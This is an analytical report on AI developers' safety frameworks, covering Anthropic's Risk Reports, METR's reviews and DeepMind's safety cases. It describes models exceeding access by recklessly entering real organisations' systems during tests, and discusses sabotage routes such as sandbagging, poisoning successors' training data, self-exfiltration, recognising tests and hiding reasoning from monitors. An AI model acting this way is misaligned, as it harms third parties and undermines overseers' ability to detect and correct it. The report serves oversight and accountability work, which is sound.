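An appendix to the policy explains why Anthropic now prefers arguments to lists of controls. Anthropic still uses AI Safety Levels to describe the protections it has today. For future models, it found that a specific list was "overly rigid", so the policy describes the kind of argument a developer should make and which attackers or other actors the argument should address. This is closer to safety engineering than the old policy was, because a developer writing a safety case also starts from a claim and chooses the evidence for it.

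The disadvantage is that outsiders find it much harder to check whether an argument is strong than whether a company has a particular control. The policy does not define "strong", and Anthropic admits that companies may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. It would like third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate, preferably under national regulation. Until then, auditors and standards bodies could take on this role voluntarily.

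Another appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them use the term "highly capable", which means that a model has crossed the automated research threshold.

- *Anthropic is in the lead.* If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
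- *Competitors are careful.* If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay as needed to do so.
- *A competitor has a better safeguard.* If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it will not necessarily delay anything.

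Only the first commitment explicitly requires Anthropic to have a strong argument of its own. Neither commitment to delay covers a close race with a careless competitor. Suppose three companies are about to build highly capable models and one of them has poor safeguards. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and not all its competitors can make a strong argument, so it doesn't have to delay. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy.

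### What a Risk Report has to contain

Anthropic had already used the name "risk report" in October 2025, for a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It said it chose that name over "safety case" because it was not claiming to have reached a set level of risk. The name is accurate because a Risk Report, unlike a safety case, can serve its purpose even when its conclusion is that the risk is high.

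For each threat in a Risk Report, Anthropic has to explain how it chose the threat, what the tests showed, which safeguards are in place and how well they work. It then has to assess the residual risk and discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold in the table and, where relevant, whether Anthropic meets the industry recommendation. Finally, it has to assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. This weighing of risks and benefits replaces the old policy's promise to keep risk "below acceptable levels".

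In each report, Anthropic also has to disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in the previous one, missed Roadmap goals, and decisions to use models internally that no earlier report covered. It has to say whether those decisions still look reasonable. This could be one of the more useful requirements, since readers can compare Anthropic's stated plans with its later account of what it did.

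A report covers all models publicly deployed as of a given date, up to 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models if Anthropic decides that they pose significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, so a model can be on sale for months before a report covers it. The company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it has 30 days after recognising those risks to publish the analysis. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) still approves relevant development and deployment decisions based on the company's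 risk assessments.

### Approval and outside review

Anthropic's specialists draft the report, and other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. The company will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments too. The CEO and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. Promptly after they approve the report, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) receive it with the internal feedback. Under the previous policy, they had to receive the equivalent documents before the company went ahead with a release.

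If marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the Board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The trust had no such vote under the old policy.

An extra check makes sense because every company can use the same excuse. If each of five developers argues that its model adds little to the danger from the other four, all five go ahead and the total risk stays high. When Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high and relies partly on this reasoning, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. It must also set out any benefits of continuing and say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. But the policy does not say who decides whether marginal risk played a "major" role, even though that decision determines whether the Board and the trust get a vote.

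External review is compulsory when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that Anthropic has removed so much important information that readers cannot meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The RSO, the CEO, the Board or the trust can each find that a report is significantly redacted. The rule gives Anthropic a good reason to publish enough for readers to judge, since doing so avoids compulsory review. A report on a model below the automated research threshold needs no external review, even if it is heavily redacted, unless the trust asks for one.

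Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can mislead. Their income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also cannot have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic consults the Board on its choice of reviewer and needs the trust's approval.

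The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. They publish their view of the reasoning, the evidence and the redactions. They cannot reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost, but they can criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review.

The timing of the review weakens it as a check. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers after the CEO and the RSO have approved it, and within a week of giving it to the Board and the trust. It asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the Board and the trust consider the report, and that it may require this later.

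### From version 3.1 to the end of 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four times in less than five months. In version 3.1, of 2 April, it clarified that the automated research threshold concerned the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. It also stated that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it.

Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave the LTBT the power to request external review and approve the reviewers, and the right to regular briefings. These are probably the most important governance improvements since the rewrite, because they allow someone other than Anthropic's executives to start a review.

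In version 3.3, of 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The original threshold covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new one covers models that could stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could design and use a weapon without recruiting one. This is harder for a model to reach, but Anthropic also lowered the required scale of harm, from damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it or worse.

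Version 3.4, of 8 July, changed the automated research threshold again. If AI progress would otherwise have slowed to half its usual speed, and AI tools doubled it back to normal, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the overall pace would not be accelerating. The company said the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

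The same version introduced the 30-day limit on how old a report's coverage can be, required Anthropic to disclose each redaction at a high level, and let it split a report among several reviewers. It also narrowed access inside the company. All staff with regular clearance used to be entitled to the unredacted report, but Anthropic now has to give it to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest. This matters a little for external review because Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much.

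Anthropic had not replaced version 3.4 by early December, but on 10 November it wrote in a securities filing that it had met the policy's automated research threshold, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. On 5 November, METR had written in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

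The November finding revealed a flaw in the policy's drafting. External review depends on whether a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, but a company can now meet the threshold through its pace of progress even if no particular model does. Anthropic judged that its newest model at the time, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. The policy is unclear on whether a redacted report on such models now needs an outside reviewer.

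### The dispute over the rewrite

Many people had understood the old policy as a promise to stop if Anthropic could not make a model safe enough. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle, so he paid less attention to its exact wording than he normally would.

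Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, had expected this complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which gave his own views. He argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. He also accepted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was, in his words, "binding ourselves to the mast", and that this was the company's fault.

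In an online reply to Karnofsky, one reader wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Another had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the duty to pause. Karnofsky answered that a completely new kind of risk policy was always likely to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

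Karnofsky is right that the old promise had conditions, since the 2024 footnote on competitors let Anthropic lower its safeguards in some cases. But the critics are also partly right, because Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of using that exception. Anthropic's right to revise the promise is a poor defence if its own staff were presenting the promise as firm.

Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They later decided it was better for Anthropic to drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks, including those of internal models. They reasoned that if Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have either fallen behind or used the exception, and using the exception would have tempted it to understate the risk its own models added. They changed their minds partly because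 they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

They still had serious objections. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors did less. Now it starts from weaker ones and adds to them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised, with little downside, minimum spending on its safety goals or Board approval for releases above a certain level of capability. They argued that if collective action was the real problem, the company should have been pushing harder for regulation.

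Anthropic's CEO partly met that last demand in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed US legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of AI development. He also defended the strategy behind Anthropic's voluntary policies, which is to adopt responsible practices and rely on competition for staff and customers to spread them. He conceded the company had made many mistakes, but thought its record supported the approach. He still considered a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

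Anthropic accompanied the essay with a pause of its own. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had suspended the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reported that the delay was for six weeks and that Amodei said he might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The pause was partly meant to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, for which version 3.4 has no threshold.

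## Anthropic's published risk reports and what outside reviewers found

Anthropic published four long assessments of catastrophic risk between October 2025 and August 2026. Two deal only with sabotage by a misaligned model. The other two, its first Risk Reports, also cover automated research and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed all or part of each assessment, and each time it agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but objected to some of the evidence or reasoning.

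| Document | Date | Main models | Anthropic's conclusion | What METR saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Sabotage Risk Report | 28 October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low but not negligible risk of sabotage | Full text, internal material, written answers, one staff interview |
| Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible risk of sabotage | Full text, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions |
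| Risk Report: February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Very low risk from misalignment and from automated research | Extra internal material on automated research |
| Risk Report: August 2026 | 14 August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low risk from misalignment and from automated research | Misalignment: the internal report only. Automated research: the internal report and extensive company data |

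### The pilot report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, wrote that Anthropic had never prepared a complete affirmative case on misalignment and knew of no other developer that had. Anthropic's policy did not yet require one, so they wrote a practice version about models already on sale. They focused on Claude Opus 4 and mostly used evidence up to 20 August 2025. They avoided the term "safety case", but a later talk about the pilot was titled *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*.

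The top claim was that Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic supported it with three general claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially ones that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
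- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic did not think these claims were enough alone, so it also examined nine ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. For example, a model could deliberately do poor work on safety research, corrupt the data used to train its successors, or copy itself out of the company and keep running. For each route, Anthropic listed the obstacles and estimated how much each helped. The evidence included tests of ability, an audit of the model's behaviour, experience with released models, and trials in which auditors looked for flaws researchers had planted in a model.

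Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. The team had the same information as the report's writers, checked their facts and redid some of the analysis. It disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. Its members did not draft the report, but they work for Anthropic.

METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it completed only one interview before publication. It found no substantial inconsistencies.

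One of METR's questions led Anthropic to find a mistake. Opus 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic monitors that reasoning for signs of trouble. If training rewards or penalises what the model writes there, the model may learn to keep bad intentions out of it. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put only negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outsider who could read only the finished report would have had no reason to ask. Anthropic later said the exercise had led it to change its training so that models' reasoning would be more faithful and easier to monitor.

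METR listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier draft of its review, and 9 and 3 in the published version. The main remaining dispute was about what Opus 4 could hide. Anthropic had argued that the model could not conceal its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR thought that recognising a test might be a simple task. If Opus 4 could recognise tests without writing anything down, its good behaviour in them would be weaker evidence. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

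A confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. METR could not verify some of what it saw, including Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models.

### Why Opus 4.6 got a report of its own

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but it was finding such judgements harder to make. It wrote a sabotage report anyway, so that less would depend on this judgement being correct. Anthropic planned to publish the report shortly after the model's launch, so customers were using Opus 4.6 before outsiders could read it.

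The top claim was the same as in the pilot, but the support for it had changed. Anthropic no longer argued that the model was unreliable on tasks lasting more than tens of minutes. It argued that:

- its training methods were relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent goals;
- its alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6;
- the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment;
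- the model was not good enough at reasoning in secret or carrying out long plans to do ambitious harm under the existing monitoring and security.

The assessment drew on simulated situations, study of the model's inner workings, monitoring of early use, and outside testing, and more of the argument now depended on trusting the model. Anthropic worked through eight of the pilot's nine routes to catastrophe, leaving out leaks that sabotage the developer.

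METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* accepts the report's top claim but marks as "uncertain" one of the four supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 could not hide its goals. METR expected the model to recognise many of the artificial test situations. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought there might be more.

METR's other big objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of how much the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a small survey of employees, and METR doubted that a survey would reliably detect a worrying new ability. METR also wanted more predictions that could turn out wrong, such as which long tasks the model would fail.

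METR learned some things privately that are not in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that rewarded power-seeking, and the scan had failed on 4% of them. A basic manual check made METR much less worried about those. Anthropic also told METR that its test of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. The weaker ability was mildly good news, but the problems with the test made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

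METR reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March. In both reviews, it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model, so METR's agreement in March does not fully vindicate the argument available at launch.

Anthropic had listed the conditions under which its conclusion would carry over to later models, but METR also noticed that the list left out the condition that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale. The model could have better chances to sabotage work at a rival with weaker safeguards than at Anthropic.

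### The February Risk Report and the staff survey

Anthropic published its first full Risk Report on 24 February 2026, the day its new policy took effect. In it, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would lead to a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

METR reviewed this section and reported in May that it agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence "inadequate to establish this". If METR had seen only the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research.

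The main problem was again a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people give badly calibrated answers to similar questions.

A survey with few respondents can miss a view that many employees hold. Suppose ten employees answer and none of them thinks a model can do a researcher's job. By the same calculation as for the 300 failed test attempts described earlier, up to about 26% of the staff could still think it can.

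Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In the example, leaving out the missing answer would raise the limit only from 26% to about 28%. But if the tenth person would have said yes, the limit would rise to about 39%, and the company could no longer report that nobody had said yes.

METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation, when AI could speed up research a great deal, and create some of the same dangers, while people still did part of the work. METR recommended a bigger survey with finer answer options, along with measures that would reveal faster progress earlier. Anthropic planned changes to the public report in response, and METR wrote an updated review to cover them. METR still advised people to read the original review, which judged the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

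Anthropic then released a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and published a separate analysis of the model's alignment risks on 7 April. Three days later, Anthropic corrected a statement about its safeguards. According to the list of changes in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

### The August argument on misalignment

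The August Risk Report is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. Its section on misalignment contains the most explicit argument in any of the four documents, in which Anthropic set out eight claims.

| | Claim | Part in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | They probably cannot do serious harm unnoticed |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Covers flaws that Anthropic has found |
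| 3 | Unknown severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely | Covers hidden bad goals that are always present |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that depends on context is low | Covers hidden flaws that appear only in some situations |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Backs up claims 2 and 4 |
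| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Backs up claim 3 |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | No important route to harm is missing |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Covers people who give a model bad goals on purpose |

The claims divide misalignment into four sources, and the total risk is roughly the sum of what each source contributes after safeguards:

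*R* ≈ (*K* + *C*)(1 − *s*) + *P*(1 − *t*) + *E*

Here *K*, *C* and *P* are the expected harm from known, context-dependent and pervasive misalignment, before safeguards. *E* is the risk from deliberate engineering. *s* is the chance that safeguards stop harm from known or context-dependent misalignment, and *t* is the chance that they stop a model with pervasive bad goals.

Anthropic is less confident in *t* than in *s*. A model that always has bad goals can look for weaknesses in its monitoring all the time, while one that misbehaves only in rare situations is less likely to have prepared. The argument about pervasive misalignment therefore relies mainly on *P* being small. To use invented numbers, if *P* is 1% and safeguards work 60% of the time, the remaining risk is 0.4%. If *P* is 10%, the safeguards would have to work 96% of the time to keep the risk at the same level.

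This helps explain why Anthropic spends about twelve pages on the claim that hidden pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, more than on any other claim, and about one page on whether safeguards would stop it. Anthropic supports the first claim with four weaker sub-claims, including that its alignment assessment would probably have found such misalignment.

The claim about covert capabilities is probably the most important, though, because the estimates of *P*, *s* and *t* all depend on it. A model that was very good at acting unnoticed could behave well during the assessment, which would make *P* larger than Anthropic thinks, and could also get past the monitoring, which would make both *s* and *t* smaller. All three errors would increase the risk together. Anthropic's list of limitations begins with the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.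 Anthropic calls strong covert capabilities only "unlikely", and this is an inability argument, so it will weaken as models improve.

Anthropic divides its claim about safeguards into use inside the company and use by customers. For internal use, it considers reversible harm, irreversible harm, and "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many projects. It thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in each case. It is only somewhat confident in the safeguards for customer use, but thinks catastrophic harm is less likely to start there than inside the company.

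The remaining limitations are that abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that context-dependent flaws might be worse or harder to find than it expects. The threat-modelling claim gets about two pages, which seems short for the assumption that nothing important is missing from the other seven.

Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. A model can find inconsistencies in a long document, but Claude has an obvious conflict of interest in reviewing whether Claude models are trustworthy, and its objections could be unreliable in the very way the assessment is meant to rule out.

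### Why "very low" became "low"

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic explained in a later system card that the change reflected "increased uncertainty" after it disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. It thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

Anthropic had disclosed three incidents on 30 July, two weeks before the report, and found a fourth in August. In all four, Claude models got into real outside organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had been too quick to dismiss signs that the systems were real, and had pursued their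 tasks recklessly. It did not find that they had tried to conceal their actions.

These incidents are better evidence of recklessness than of secret goals, so they do not directly contradict the claim about pervasive misalignment. They do show that serious misbehaviour could go unnoticed. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts, but that scan missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which Anthropic came across only while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident of similar severity.

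The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It therefore happened before Anthropic wrote its February reports and before METR was reassured by weeks of public use without a major incident. METR was referring to the released model, so the incident does not contradict its statement. But a lack of known incidents is weak evidence if the company has not yet checked the transcripts where incidents would appear.

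The August report also revealed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap began when Anthropic first released a model under ASL-3. Its Safeguards Report at the time contained detailed evidence that the classifiers were hard to beat, but that evidence did not apply to conversations on which the classifiers did not run. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also raised its risk rating for known weapons because of the gap, though not above "low".

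Anthropic did not have to reveal all of this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the value of periodic Risk Reports. He found some of the news alarming, but he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to admit to all of them.

### METR's reviews in October and November

METR published two reviews of the August report, one on misalignment and one on automated research. Neither covers the weapons section, where the classifier failure appeared.

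Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They called the review "relatively lightweight" because they had only the internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized the review as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

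Anthropic could have removed any part of the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but changed none of its conclusions. The veto still matters, because the public might never have learned of a blocked review. METR's limited access for this review was also unfortunate, because Anthropic had just raised its rating for misalignment, and METR's most useful discovery in the pilot had come from asking about material outside the report. METR expects different terms in future.

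METR had much better access for its work on automated research, which it published on 5 November. Anthropic gave it data on training, computing power and unreleased models, along with forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but it thought those models could plausibly have crossed the automated research threshold, which it called an early-warning threshold.

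The threshold requires the pace of progress to double. In the public report, Anthropic said its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic's statement was literally true, but readers could not tell whether the company was just short of the threshold or far below it. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by July.

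If they had, any heavily redacted report on them would have required an outside review. METR did review the section, but published its findings almost three months after the report came out.

METR also published a broader study of Anthropic's rate of progress. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

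Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. The assessment is more trustworthy than a company's word alone, but readers have to trust METR's judgement where they would normally examine the evidence.

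Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material, thought the threshold had been crossed by November. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) also explains why a doubled pace implies a much larger change in researchers' work.

Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimated about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and Anthropic's growth figures from 2025 lead to a similar estimate. The 35-fold yearly gain was the product of a 4.2-fold gain from computing power and an 8.4-fold gain from methods. Because gains compound, doubling the pace means squaring the yearly gain, to about 1,200-fold. If computing power still contributed 4.2-fold, methods would have to contribute almost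 300-fold, which is about 2.7 times their old pace on a logarithmic scale.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally, so the boost to labour has to be the square of the boost to methods. To allow for uncertainty, she used a range of 2 to 3 times for methods, which gives 4 to 9 times for labour. She raised her estimate to about 10 times because new ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally reported a boost of about 12 times. Their figure gives hers only limited support, because METR had warned in May about relying on staff's impressions of how much a model helps them.

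### The November determination

Anthropic changed its public position over about two weeks, in filings for its stock market listing. Zinner compared three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

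A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the system card is about one model, which Anthropic thought was not close to replacing all its researchers and engineers, while the filing is about the company's overall pace. The policy also lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

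METR's tests fit the narrower judgement. METR (2026) thought that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up from the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. This support is weaker than it might seem, because METR made these observations in September, before finishing its deeper study of the company, and Anthropic could edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was unconvinced by the system card, and included "We Are Being Gaslit" in the heading of his discussion of its section on automated research.

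Including expectations in the threshold makes sense for this danger, because a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. A company that waited for proof would always act late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw some of the forecasts, but Anthropic would not let it publish them.

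The determination put Anthropic's own plan for this threshold into effect. It did not require the company to stop developing or releasing models, or to make the strong argument that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry.

Anthropic would have to make that argument if it had a clear lead in highly capable models. The determination suggests it may soon have such a model, but OpenAI and Google are building models of similar strength, so Anthropic probably cannot show it is well ahead. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further.

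## Google DeepMind: the safety case as a condition of release

Google DeepMind is the only one of the three companies whose framework requires a document it calls a safety case. Since February 2025, it has promised not to put a model with certain dangerous abilities on general release until an internal group has approved a safety case for that model. It has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), and the safety case has a different role in each.

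| | 1.0, May 2024 | 2.0, February 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | None | An "assessable argument" that severe risks "have been minimised to an appropriate level" | The same, with "reduced" for "minimised" | The same as 3.0, with "acceptable" for "appropriate" |
| Trigger | None yet | Model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for misuse, which then included AI research | Model reaches a CCL for misuse or AI research | Same as 3.0 |
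| What has to wait for approval | Nothing yet | General release | All external release; for AI research CCLs, also large-scale internal use | All external release; for AI research CCLs, also high-risk internal use |
| Reviewer | None | "Appropriate corporate governance body" | "Appropriate governance function" | "Appropriate governance function" |

### Version 1.0: tests and response plans

In version 1.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind mentioned safety cases only in a table of possible protections for deployed models. The levels ran from 0, ordinary safety training and filters, to 3, which would prevent people from accessing a dangerous ability at all. The company called achieving level 3 an open research problem.

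Level 2 called for a safety case, which would set a target for how robust the safeguards had to be, given the model's abilities and the setting. Google DeepMind would deploy the model only after tests showed that the safeguards met the target. The aim was to keep the number of incidents below a limit chosen in advance. This is more concrete than anything in the later versions, none of which requires a target before testing starts. But the company described the levels as illustrative and had not yet matched them to particular abilities, so no model needed a safety case.

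The company did ask for testing. It described seven CCLs in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development (ML R&D). It aimed to run "early warning evaluations" after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still at least one such interval away from a CCL.

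This schedule left no slack. Suppose a model would reach a CCL at an effective compute of *D*, and the tests give a warning from *D*/6. A model tested just below *D*/6 would produce no warning, and the next tests could come after a sixfold increase in compute, when the model was just below *D*. The warning could therefore arrive as the model reached the CCL. Anthropic had the same margin at the time, but it tested more often, which left some slack.

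Once a model triggered the tests, Google DeepMind would write a response plan. If the right protections were not ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests. It did not say who would approve the plan.

Google DeepMind aimed to have the framework working by early 2025. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented it as preparation for risks beyond those posed by the models of the time. One forum post about the six-page document was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

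### The 2.0 procedure, step by step

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind dropped the graded levels and applied a version of the Level 2 process to every misuse CCL. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains that "all critical capabilities warrant this thorough mitigation process". The process has four steps.

1. *Build the safeguards and write the argument.* Staff develop protections such as safety training, misuse filters and plans for responding to incidents. They test these against their account of how harm could occur, and write a safety case that considers how likely misuse is and how bad it would be. They do both together, so a gap in the argument can lead to a better safeguard.
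2. *Review the argument.* A corporate governance body decides whether the safety case is adequate for each CCL the model has reached. Good protection against biological misuse does not make up for poor protection against cyberattacks.
3. *Release the model.* General release can happen only after approval.
4. *Keep both up to date.* Staff update the safety case as red-teamers find weaknesses and as the company's understanding of the threats changes. They may also update the safeguards.

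The third step applied only to general release, which Google DeepMind defined as public deployment for production use "without the imposition of significant user or use restrictions". This left a large gap, because the company could offer a restricted preview to outside customers before anyone had approved a safety case. Version 3.0 closed the gap by extending the rule to all external deployments.

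Version 3.0 also changed the fourth step. Important updates to a safety case now had to go back to the reviewers, which version 2.0 had not required. But the company no longer promised to update the safety case, saying only that it might if monitoring after release showed a need.

Google DeepMind's definition of a safety case is looser than the one in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which version 2.0 cites. That paper requires the argument to have a structure, rest on evidence and concern a particular use. Google DeepMind's definition mentions none of these, though the "assessable" argument it calls for presumably has to be clear enough for a reviewer to judge. The procedure partly makes up for this by requiring testing, but a short memo with some test results might still meet the definition.

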